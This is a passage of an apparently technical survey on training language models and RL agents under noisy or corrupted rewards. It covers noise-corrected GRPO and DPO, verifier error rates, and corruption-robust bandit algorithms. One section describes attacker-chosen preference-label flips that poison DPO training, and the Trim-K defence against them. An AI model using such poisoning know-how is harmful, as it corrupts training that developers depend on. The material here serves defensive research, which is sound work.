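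Cai and colleagues deliberately gave the forward correction false values of ρ1 between 0.1 and 0.3 when the true value was 0.2, and the results barely changed. They take this as a sign of robustness. The same result would be expected if the correction works mainly by changing the baseline and normalisation, since the exact value of ρ1 would then matter little. Running the same code with a constant chosen without regard to the verifier would help to tell the two explanations apart.

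### Results with simulated and real verifiers

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. In the first experiments, they flipped true rewards at random, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. Both corrections scored higher than uncorrected training on average and came close to training on true rewards.

In a harder test, ρ0 was 0.2 throughout, but ρ1 depended on the answer's format: 0.05 for ordinary formats and 0.45 for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the required box. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Removing bias cannot account for gains this large, because neither correction takes the format into account. Both still only shift and rescale the marks, so any preference for ordinary formats that the noise creates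 remains.

The uncorrected runs also did worse than this much noise should cause. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, J is 0.7, yet uncorrected training cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Training on true rewards left the score at 73.9%, and both corrections kept it within 0.3 points of that. Other uncorrected training has withstood far more noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. The corrections may have helped mainly by stabilising a training set-up that was already fragile.

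The gains were smaller with real verifiers. Each number below is the average percentage of correct answers over the six benchmarks, with one try per question. In the "rechecks" column, TinyV's verdict replaced the rule-based mark on the answers it rechecked, without correction to the gradient.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based marks | Language-model marks | Rules with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
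|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat plain rule-based marks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The smallest Qwen model gained 2.1 points, mostly from two sets of AIME competition problems, on each of which it improved by more than 5 points. Its scores on MATH-500 and Minerva Math fell slightly. When the models had eight tries at each question, the share of questions answered correctly at least once rose for two models and fell for the other two, by 0.2 and 0.9 points.

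Rechecks alone lowered the average for three of the four models, even though they corrected some false rejections. This is weak evidence against the paper's explanation. Correcting false rejections should have helped if they were the main obstacle, but TinyV checked only a tenth of the rejected answers and probably accepted some wrong ones.

Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which the forward correction failed. Zhu and Kang (2026) used answer keys that contained some of the model's own wrong answers, and the correction did not help even with the true noise rates. When the key is wrong, the verifier accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one every time that question comes up, so subtracting a constant from the marks does not change which answer training favors.

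### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same cancellation and changes the normalisation as well as the reward. The method has one version for ordinary GRPO and one for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The Dr. GRPO version applies the backward correction and then subtracts the group mean. Subtracting the mean cancels the correction's shift, so the correction only multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J. This scaling matters because noise shrinks the reward part but not the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and the penalty has strength β. Without the correction, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(J/β). If β is 0.5, the success rate rises to 65% with a perfect verifier, but only to 40%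 when J is 0.5.

The correction restores the 65%, but halving the penalty would too. When the penalty is very weak, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments (β = 0.001), the final compromise hardly depends on J. Noise then mainly slows learning, which lowers accuracy if the number of training steps is fixed.

Ordinary GRPO needs a further step, because noise also changes the standard deviation in the denominator. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate what the variance of the true rewards would have been:

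Z = Var(corrected rewards) − [ r̄ ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − r̄) ρ0(1 − ρ0) ] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's average corrected reward, and the subtracted term is the variance that the verifier's errors add. If half the answers are truly correct, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. Subtracting the 0.255 added by the errors leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. The algorithm divides by √Z, with a lower limit on Z in case a small group gives a negative estimate.

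Unlike the correction for Dr. GRPO, this one scales each question's update by a factor that depends on how often the model answers correctly. With the same error rates, the factor is about 1.4 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 3.2 for one it gets right 2% of the time. The correction can therefore change the direction of the total update, even though it doesn't change the direction for any single question.

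To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data with known answers as a calibration set, spoil half of the correct answers by altering numbers or adding bugs to code, and count the verifier's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gives 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. Spoiled answers may be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes, in which case ρ0 would be higher in training than in calibration.

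The verifiers in the main tests were *reward models*, language models trained to score answers. The first, a Llama model, had a ρ0 of 0.216 and a ρ1 of 0.324, giving a J of 0.46. The second, AceMath, had a ρ0 of 0.020 and a ρ1 of 0.392, giving a J of 0.59. The figures show accuracy on GSM8K.

| Algorithm | Trained model | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama | 72.6 | 74.9 |
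| Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 72.4 | 75.2 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. The gains on programming problems were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama, using a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs.

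Some of these differences may be due to chance. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the backward correction with ordinary normalisation, which by their own argument gives the same update as no correction. With the Llama reward model it scored 72.8, compared with 76.5 for no correction, and with AceMath it scored 73.1, compared with 72.4. Since the two methods are mathematically the same, the 3.7-point gap with the Llama model is more likely to come from variation between runs, though they read it as proof that the variance adjustment is necessary. Four of the six gains in the table are smaller than that gap.

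The correction helped in all six cases and in every Dr. GRPO test with simulated noise, and this consistency is more convincing than any single figure. With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.3, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0 to 68.5 on GSM8K, above the 65.7 the model reached with true rewards. Removing bias cannot explain why the model did better than with true rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularises training. But the larger updates may simply have suited this model better than the original settings did, and training on true rewards with a weaker penalty or larger steps might have gained as much.

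### Soft weights and hard filters

Some developers train language models without known correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. Most of these rewards can be correct even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the model's wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned 0.

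A second verifier can improve the vote. According to the survey, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a verifier with access to tools, but only 25% to 39% of the answers it passed were correct. Performance fell when they used it as a hard filter. When they instead gave extra weight in the vote to the answers it passed, the trained models beat those trained on plain majority votes in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

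A verifier that is wrong about most of the answers it passes can still be informative if correct answers are rare. If 10% of all answers are correct, but 30% of the answers that pass are correct, a pass raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1:9 to 3:7, almost a fourfold increase.

Giving extra weight to the answers a verifier passes lets a weak verifier change the result of a close vote without overturning a clear one. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42, and ten tries give four votes for 40, three for 42 and three for other values. If the verifier passes two of the 42s and each pass doubles a vote, 42 wins by five votes to four. On another question where 42 is correct, it might have six votes and 40 only two, with the verifier passing just the two 40s. Deleting every answer the verifier rejects would make 40 the answer key, but with doubled votes 42 still wins by six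 to four.

### Random flips in preference labels

Preference data can also contain false labels, for example when a tired labeller marks the worse of two answers as better. *Robust DPO* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) corrects for randomly flipped labels in direct preference optimisation by applying the altered loss that Natarajan and colleagues devised for classification.

Ordinary DPO calculates a margin z for each pair of answers. Relative to the reference model, it measures how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other, and multiplies the difference by β. The loss is

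ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and σ(z) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. Swapping the two answers changes z to −z.

If each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, with ε below one half, the corrected loss ℓ̂ must equal the true loss on average, whichever answer is really better:

(1 − ε) ℓ̂(z) + ε ℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(z)

ε ℓ̂(z) + (1 − ε) ℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(−z)

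Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

ℓ̂(z) = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The denominator is the signal factor J for a channel with ρ0 = ρ1 = ε. Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(z) − ε z / (1 − 2ε)

The correction adds a constant push towards the recorded preference. Suppose many labellers compare the same two answers, and 70% of the recorded labels favour the first after 20% of labels were flipped at random. Ordinary DPO learns a preference of 70%. The corrected loss is lowest at the true preference, (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 83%. Both versions favour the first answer, but ordinary DPO underestimates how strongly labellers prefer it.

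Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the correction riskier. As z grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero, but the added term falls without limit. A flexible model can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of every recorded preference, including the false ones. The developer has to prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large changes to the model.

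### Flips chosen by an attacker

The flip-corrected loss assumes that every label is equally likely to be false. An attacker can instead pick the pairs whose flips do the most damage, as in Yang, Xu and Lai's attack on DPO. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), they propose a defence that, like the attack, relies on the fixed shift that each flip causes in the gradient of a log-linear policy. The length of that shift, called the pair's *impact score*, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the learner can compute it before training even if the data is already poisoned. *Trim-K* deletes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Like uncertainty weighting, it does not try to identify the false labels.

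Deleting pairs introduces an error of its own, because the remaining pairs may pull the model in a different direction from the full dataset. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K deleted scores and s the highest score that remains. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the one for the full, unpoisoned dataset by at most

(K s + S) / N + K s / (N − K)

The first part of the formula bounds the error from deletion, and the second bounds the error from flips among the remaining pairs. Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is always smaller than the formula's bound. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the damage under Trim-K but can't be used to show that Trim-K is better than no defence.

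Whether Trim-K is better than no defence depends on how much error the deletion actually causes. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 100, and the deleted pairs each have a score of 0.2, while the highest remaining score is 0.05. The limit on the error is 0.0020 without a defence and 0.0030 with Trim-K. But if the deleted pairs largely duplicate information in the others, the error from deletion is close to zero in practice, and only about 0.0005 remains. Deletion can do as much harm as the attack if those pairs contain information found nowhere else.

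A second version, *Soft-Trim-K*, keeps every pair but gradually reduces the weight of those with high scores. Yang and colleagues tested both versions on three public preference datasets. Deletion helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs, while soft weights gave a more gradual trade-off between protection and lost information. They also prove that, however long training lasts, the final parameters stay within a fixed distance of those from unpoisoned training, as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region. That distance is the gradient error divided by a measure of the loss's curvature, so it can be large when the loss is nearly flat. A quadratic penalty on the parameters increases this curvature but adds further bias.

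## Bias and variance compared on one example

Trim-K deletes preference pairs, and robust DPO corrects for flipped labels. Deletion can bias an estimate, while correction increases its variance. Both effects are easy to calculate for two actions, A and B. A actually succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, but their sensors record 58% and 65%.

### What inversion costs

The corrected reward is (observed reward − ρ0)/J. Subtracting ρ0 leaves the variance unchanged, and dividing by J divides the variance by J². A reward of 0 or 1 with mean m has a variance of m(1 − m), which gives these figures for a single try:

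| Action | True variance | Observed variance | J | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436 | 0.8 | 0.2436 / 0.64 = 0.38 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 | 0.5 | 0.2275 / 0.25 = 0.91 |

B's observed rewards vary slightly less than its true ones. The variance rises only when the correction doubles the distance between a reported failure and a reported success, from 1 to 2. This adds 0.66 to B's variance. The term that El Mansouri and colleagues subtract when they estimate the true variance splits this increase by type of error, with 0.48 from false positives and 0.18 from false negatives.

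After n tries of each action, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((v_A + v_B)/n), where v_A and v_B are the variances per try. The true difference is 0.1, so it equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.05:

n = (v_A + v_B) / 0.05²

With true rewards, n = (0.24 + 0.25)/0.0025 = 196 tries of each. With corrected rewards, n = (0.3806 + 0.91)/0.0025, or about 517. The learner then picks A about 98% of the time. Without correction, it would pick A only about 1% of the time after the same 517 tries.

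Correction helps even with much less data. After 100 tries of each action, it raises the chance of picking A from about 15% to 81%.

### Trimming the same rewards

Suppose the learner instead deletes the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of each action's rewards. In 100 typical tries of B, the sensor reports 35 failures and 65 successes. Trimming leaves 25 failures and 55 successes, so the average rises from 0.65 to 55/80 = 0.69. For A, trimming leaves 32 failures and 48 successes, an average of 0.60. B's false lead grows from 7 points to almost 9. Moving the extreme values to a cut-off instead of deleting them would change nothing, because the cut-offs would be 0 and 1.

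Trimming gives the right answer for A because of a special property of binary rewards. Deleting a share ζ from each end changes an average of m to

(m − ζ) / (1 − 2ζ)

This is the correction for a sensor with ρ0 = ρ1 = ζ, and A's sensor has these error rates when ζ is 10%. For B, the learner would have to delete 40% of the records from the top and 10% from the bottom, which would leave 25 successes and 25 failures. To choose those percentages, it would need to know ρ0 and ρ1. If it knew them, inversion would give the same answer without deleting any records.

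Even a filter that recognised every false record would not solve the problem. B's 100 records include 20 false successes and 5 false failures. Deleting them leaves 45 true successes and 30 true failures, a success rate of 60%. A's records include 4 false successes and 6 false failures, and deleting those leaves 54 true successes and 36 true failures, also 60%. The two actions tie because B's sensor misreports failures more often than successes, so most of the B records that the filter deletes are failures recorded as successes.

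| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.58 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| Trimming 10% from each end | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Deleting every false record | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Inversion | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

### When a few rewards are extreme

Trimming does much better on a different dataset. Suppose an action always has a true reward of 1, and an attacker changes 5 of 100 recorded rewards to 100. The average is then (95 × 1 + 5 × 100)/100 = 5.95. Deleting the five highest and five lowest values removes all the false rewards and five true ones, which leaves 90 rewards of 1 and an average of 1.

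Inversion could also work if the learner knew that the attacker changes each 1 to 100 with a probability of 5% and always leaves a true 100 unchanged. The correction would count each 1 as −4.21 and each 100 as 100, so the expected average would be 1. But the corrected rewards would have a variance of about 516, even though the true reward is always 1. If the next 100 records contained three false rewards instead of five, the corrected average would be −1.08, and with seven it would be 3.08. Trimming 10% from each end would give 1 in all three cases.

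The attacker also doesn't have to follow the two-by-two confusion matrix. It can report 1,000 or −50 next time, and the matrix has no column for either. A larger matrix could include more values, but the learner would need to know the probability of each one in advance, and the attacker can change those probabilities at any time.

### Bounds on variance and sample size

Wang and colleagues prove a general limit on the variance of corrected rewards. If there are k possible reward values between 0 and R_max, then

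Var(true) ≤ Var(corrected) ≤ k² R_max² / det(M)²

Here det(M) is the determinant of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix has no inverse. For binary rewards it equals J, so the upper limit is 4/J². That gives 6.25 for A and 16 for B, far above the actual variances of 0.38 and 0.91. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the corrected variance also has a tighter limit of 1/(4J²), which is 0.39 for A and 1 for B.

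When there are many reward values, the determinant can greatly overstate how much the correction increases variance. Suppose a sensor has 17 possible readings, as many as Wang and colleagues used for the Pendulum task, and 30% of the time reports one chosen at random from all 17. The determinant is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.0033, so 1/det(M)² is about 90,000. But the correction only subtracts a constant from each reading and divides by 0.7, which roughly doubles the variance.

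Their bound on sample size has the same factor. It applies to a form of Q-learning that can ask a simulator for a reward and next state for any state-action pair. To come within x of the best possible value in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

|S| |A| T / (x² (1 − γ)² det(M)²) × log( |S| |A| T / δ )

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of rounds of updates. Compared with perfect rewards, the factor 1/det(M)² is about 1.6 when J is 0.8 and 4 when J is 0.5. If each state has its own confusion matrix, the formula uses the smallest determinant, so one bad sensor raises the bound for the whole problem.

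The proof suggests that noise often matters less than this formula implies. The learner must also estimate the value of the next state, which can be as high as 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof bounds the size of a corrected binary reward by 2/J, and the larger of these two numbers determines how many samples it requires. With γ = 0.99, the correction doesn't increase that number of samples unless J is below 0.02. The published formula leaves out this comparison. In a task with predictable next states, however, reward noise may be the main source of error.

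For A and B, the lower bound of Gajane and colleagues shows that most of the extra samples are unavoidable, which an upper bound can't show. The lower bound requires about 3.5 times as many samples of B as with perfect sensors, close to the factor of about 3.6 by which correction multiplies B's variance.

The learner needs more tries because of the noise, not the correction. If both actions had B's sensor, the learner would need 700 tries of each to separate them by two standard errors, with or without correction, because dividing by J enlarges the difference and the standard error by the same factor.

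### As J approaches zero

Suppose A and B have identical sensors that misreport successes and failures equally often. The number of tries of each action needed for a separation of two standard errors is then 200/J² − 4:

| J | Error rate of each sensor | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 196 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 796 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4,996 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 19,996 |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | about 2 million |

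When J is 0.01, the correction counts a reported success as 50.5 and a reported failure as −49.5, so a single record can distort an average over many records. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no method could learn anything from the sensors.

El Mansouri and colleagues found a similar loss in tests with simulated noise. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, and it reached 74.3% with true rewards.

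| J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 |

At J = 0.1, the correction recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. The gain was even smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.5%, compared with 65.7% under true rewards. Enlarging the update cannot restore information lost to noise. J also becomes harder to estimate as it shrinks, because the number of known answers that El Mansouri and colleagues require to estimate it within a given percentage grows as 1/J².

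Cai and colleagues found that the backward correction became less effective when they overstated the error rates, which makes the assumed J too small. They attribute this to higher variance. However, assuming J is 0.6 when it is actually 0.7 enlarges the useful and random parts of each update by the same 17%, so the effect may be closer to that of a step size that is too large.

### Mixing observed and corrected rewards

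Wang and colleagues suggest accepting some bias in return for lower variance by mixing the two kinds of reward:

mixed reward = (1 − w) × observed reward + w × corrected reward

A weight w of 0 means no correction, and 1 means full correction. The estimate of B's success rate has a bias of 0.15(1 − w) and a variance per try of 0.2275(1 + w)². The table shows its expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the per-try variance divided by the number of tries.

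| Tries of B | Observed rewards | Equal mixture | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With ten tries, correction adds more variance than it removes in squared bias. At about 30 tries the two amounts are equal, and an equal mixture of the corrected and uncorrected estimates has about a quarter less error than either alone. With more tries, the best weight on the corrected estimate rises towards 1, reaching 0.98 after 1,000 tries. A learner that uses a fixed weight below 1 keeps some of the bias however much data it collects.

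A more accurate estimate for one action doesn't always lead to a better choice between two. An equal mixture averages 0.59 for A and 0.575 for B, so A leads by only 1.5 points. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 14,600 tries of each, compared with 517 for full correction. If the corrected reward's weight, w, is below about 0.41, B stays ahead and more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues gave the corrected reward full weight in their reported experiments, so their results don't show how well mixing works in practice.

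### Averaging rewards before using them

A learner can also reduce variance by replacing each reward with an average of similar ones. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) train a network to predict the observed reward and use its prediction in the value update. In a small problem, the learner can instead use the average of all N rewards seen for the same transition, which has 1/N the variance of a single reward.

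The value update adds the reward r to the discounted value of the next state, V. Averaging the rewards reduces the variance of this sum by

(1 − 1/N) × [ Var(r) + 2 Cov(r, γV) ]

The covariance term is usually zero or positive, but it can be negative if low rewards tend to come just before valuable states. Random variation in the reward then partly cancels random variation in the next state's value, and averaging the reward removes some of that cancellation. If the covariance is negative enough, averaging makes the update noisier.

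The network also needs the right inputs. Some simulated robots lose reward for using their motors too forcefully, so a network that receives only the robot's state, and not its action, may be unable to predict the reward.

Romoff and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with three kinds of reward noise. On average, it cut the variance of the value update's target by 59.7% with normally distributed errors, 76.7% when rewards were randomly replaced by values between −1 and 1, and 62.5% when they were randomly replaced by zero. They compared the method's performance with the better of two ordinary versions of PPO, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the gap between that version and a random policy. Under the strongest normally distributed noise, the average gain was 176%. With no noise, the method did 7.6% worse, because there was little variance to remove and the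 network's prediction errors remained.

Gains varied widely across robots and types of corruption. When random values replaced 40% of rewards, the average gain was 557%, but one robot gained 2,044% and the other three between 35% and 110%. When zeros replaced 60% to 80% of rewards, the average gain was almost zero. Results also varied across Atari games. Under the strongest normally distributed noise, ordinary training scored at most 10.9 on Breakout, while the reward estimator scored 209.7, compared with about 270 without noise. On Qbert without noise, the estimator did worse than the better ordinary method, scoring 4,639 against 7,332.

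None of this noise makes the wrong action look better on average. Normally distributed errors with mean zero leave the average reward unchanged, and the two kinds of replacement only shrink it by the same proportion everywhere. An estimator would learn the observed averages for A and B, so the learner would still choose B.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar result for policy gradients. Averaging over more trajectories reduces variance, but the bias remains whenever a change in the policy changes the expected total of the reward errors. If a policy takes A with probability p, its expected reward error is

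−0.02p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 − 0.17p

Raising p therefore lowers the average error by 0.17 per unit of p, so A appears worse by 0.07 when it is actually better by 0.10.

A learner can combine averaging and inversion in either order because the correction is linear. Wang and colleagues tested five algorithms on CartPole at three noise levels. Averaging raised the corrected learner's score in 11 of the 15 cases, but usually by only a few points, which could be due to chance.

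### The methods side by side

The table extends the comparison to the main methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Source of bias | Source of variance | Data discarded | Corruption it handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Any error with a non-zero mean | Ordinary sampling | None | Zero-mean noise |
| Trimmed mean | Lost genuine extremes, false values that look ordinary | Ordinary sampling, uncertain cut-offs | A set share at each end, or none if the method moves extremes to a cut-off | Rare, extreme rewards |
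| Outlier deletion | Deleted genuine outliers, surviving false samples | Smaller dataset, random deletions | Samples with high outlier scores | Rare samples that pull hard on the fit |
| Uncertainty weighting | Remaining influence of false rewards | Low weight on scarce samples | None, but scarce samples count less | A limited total amount of corruption |
| Inversion | None if the error rates are right | Noise enlarged by 1/J for binary rewards | None | A known, fixed noise channel |
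| Mixed rewards | Part of the observed bias | Less than inversion in the example | None | A known channel with little data |
| Reward estimator | Observed bias, prediction errors | Falls as similar rewards accumulate | None | Zero-mean noise |
| Most frequent reward | False readings that outnumber true ones, random true rewards | Errors in the learned reward distribution | Overrides less frequent readings | Noise that leaves the true value most frequent |
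| Model-based repair | Model errors copied into the data | Errors in the model's predictions | Overwrites flagged values | Scattered errors that conflict with nearby records |
| Direct checks | None if the checks are right | Small number of checks | Unchecked rewards, in the simplest version | Any corruption of unchecked rewards |

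## How much must be known about the corruption rate

Inversion is unbiased only if the learner has the right error rates. Trimming and uncertainty weighting need only an upper limit on the amount of corruption, but the designer still needs a basis for choosing that limit.

| Method | What the designer supplies | If the value is too low | If the value is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Upper limit on ε | Extreme false values reach the average | More genuine extremes disappear |
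| Trim-K | Upper limit K on the number of flips | Some high-impact flips stay in | More honest pairs go |
| Uncertainty weighting | Tolerance for C | The guarantee lapses | Scarce samples count for too little, so learning slows |
| Inversion | Every entry of M | Bias in either direction | Bias in either direction |

Trimming can tolerate some underestimation of the corruption rate. Lugosi and Mendelson's version trims a fraction 8ε from each end, so with ε set to 1%, the cut-offs stay among genuine values as long as the true rate is below 4%, even if every false value falls in the half of the data that sets them. Setting ε too high can bias the estimate even on clean data. For an action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the trimmed mean is about 1, the correct value, with ε set to 1%. With ε set to 2%, the upper cut-off falls to 0, and so does the estimate.

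### A wrong error rate for B

B's sensor reports 40% of failures as successes. Suppose the learner believes the figure is 25%. It then assumes that J is 1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65, and its corrected estimate for B is

(0.65 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.615

This is above A's 0.6, so the learner picks the worse action, and more data only makes it more confident. For an action with true success rate p, the bias from wrong error rates is

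[ p × (error in ρ1) − (1 − p) × (error in ρ0) ] / assumed J

where each error is the assumed rate minus the true one. For B this gives 0.5 × 0.15/0.65 = 0.115. The two errors can also cancel. If the learner took B's ρ0 as 0.3 and its ρ1 as 0, both would be 0.1 too low, and the estimate would be exactly 0.5.

The learner doesn't need the exact value of ρ0 to choose correctly. If its other three rates are right, it prefers B to A only when it assumes that ρ0 is below 0.275. A designer who knows only that ρ0 lies between 0.3 and 0.5 can conclude that B succeeds between 37.5% and 58.3% of the time, and choose A.

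### Elimination with a known corruption level

An online learner with a limit on C can allow for corruption when it discards actions. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues for linear bandits works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In a phase of m rounds, it draws actions at random from a fixed distribution over those still in contention. It then drops every action whose estimated reward trails the best by more than

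8 √( d log(|A|T/δ) / m ) + 2Z/m

Here d is the number of features, |A| the number of actions and δ the permitted probability of failure. The first term allows for chance and the second for corruption. With Z = 1,000, the second term is 0.2 in a phase of 10,000 rounds and 0.0125 in a phase of 160,000. If Z is too small, corruption in an early phase can make the learner permanently eliminate the best action. If Z is too large, the learner keeps trying bad actions longer than necessary.

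The right Z depends on what the adversary sees: it is dC against an adaptive adversary and √d × C against a weak one, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest alteration planned for any action. The regret is then of order d√T + dC in the adaptive case and d√T + √d × C in the weak case. Liu and colleagues show that neither bound can be improved, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the corruption term is ten times as large against an adaptive adversary as against a weak one. The bound for the weak adversary also requires the learner to choose its actions at random.

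### Learners with different tolerances

When the designer does not know a limit on C, an attacker can do lasting damage by corrupting the opening episodes, because standard learners explore mostly at the beginning. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by extending an earlier bandit method that runs several learners in parallel, each tolerating more corruption than the last.

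The method tolerates corruption by running some learners rarely. If 640 episodes are corrupted, a learner that controls a random 1 in 64 episodes encounters about 10 of them. This learner gathers data slowly, but it can correct learners that run more often and have wrongly discarded a good action. The more frequent learners keep regret low when there is little corruption.

Tasks with many steps need more than this. A learner that chooses at random among the remaining actions may never reach the important states. If success requires the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine elimination with optimism, which favours actions that could still turn out to be very good, and let each learner use pooled data as well as its own. Leaving out the size of the problem, their regret bound is of order

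(1 + C)√T + C²

where C is the number of corrupted episodes.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the product of C and √T. Its algorithm treats each whole policy as an arm of a bandit and, following the bandit algorithm BARBAR, never eliminates one permanently. In each epoch, the learner samples a policy about 1/Δ² times, where Δ is the policy's estimated gap from the best policy. If an epoch has N episodes and a total corruption of c, each policy's average shifts by roughly c/N, however rarely the learner samples it. A corruption of 1,000 shifts the averages by about 0.06 in an epoch of 16,384 episodes, but by only 0.015 in the next epoch, which is four times as long. A good policy that looked bad early on can therefore recover.

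Against a weak adversary, the regret is of order

√T + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r)

where C_r is the total change to rewards and C_p the total change to transition probabilities. If only rewards are corrupt, this is √T + C_r. For an adaptive adversary, Chen and colleagues use a different algorithm, with a bound of √T + (C_p + C_r)². Both are impractical for large problems because the exploration step is computationally inefficient.

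### Testing guesses of C

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved regret of order √T + C for tabular problems, even when both rewards and transitions are corrupted and the learner doesn't know C. Their method runs copies of an existing algorithm that needs an upper bound on C, and gives each copy a different guess.

Over a million episodes, the lowest guess might be 1,024, which is close to √T, because a lower guess couldn't improve a bound that already contains √T. The copy with this guess runs in about half of the episodes, the copy with a guess of 2,048 in a quarter, the copy with 4,096 in an eighth, and so on. Each guess multiplied by its copy's share of the episodes is about 512, so each copy needs a tolerance of only about 512, plus an allowance for chance.

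If every guess is high enough, every copy should earn close to the best possible reward in its own episodes. The method scales up each copy's total reward to account for its share of the episodes, then compares the scaled totals. If the copy with the lowest guess trails one with a higher guess by more than its permitted regret plus an allowance for chance and corruption, the lowest guess must be too low, so the method discards it and starts again from the next one. A guess that is too low can pass this test only while the copy using it performs acceptably.

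The result matches the known lower limit for tabular problems. If the best policy outperforms the second-best by Δ, a refined version replaces √T with 1/Δ whenever 1/Δ is smaller. For linear decision processes, Wei and colleagues reach √T + C only with a computationally inefficient method. Their efficient method has a bound of √((1 + C)T). For a million episodes and C = 1,000, that is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 for the inefficient method.

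### What an adaptive adversary changes

Running each copy of the learner in a random share of the episodes dilutes corruption only if the adversary can't tell which copy is in control. An adaptive adversary may be able to tell from the current action, and it can then use all its alterations on the most cautious copy.

No cleverer design can fully solve this problem. Suppose a learner has a regret of at most R on clean data, and consider two worlds:

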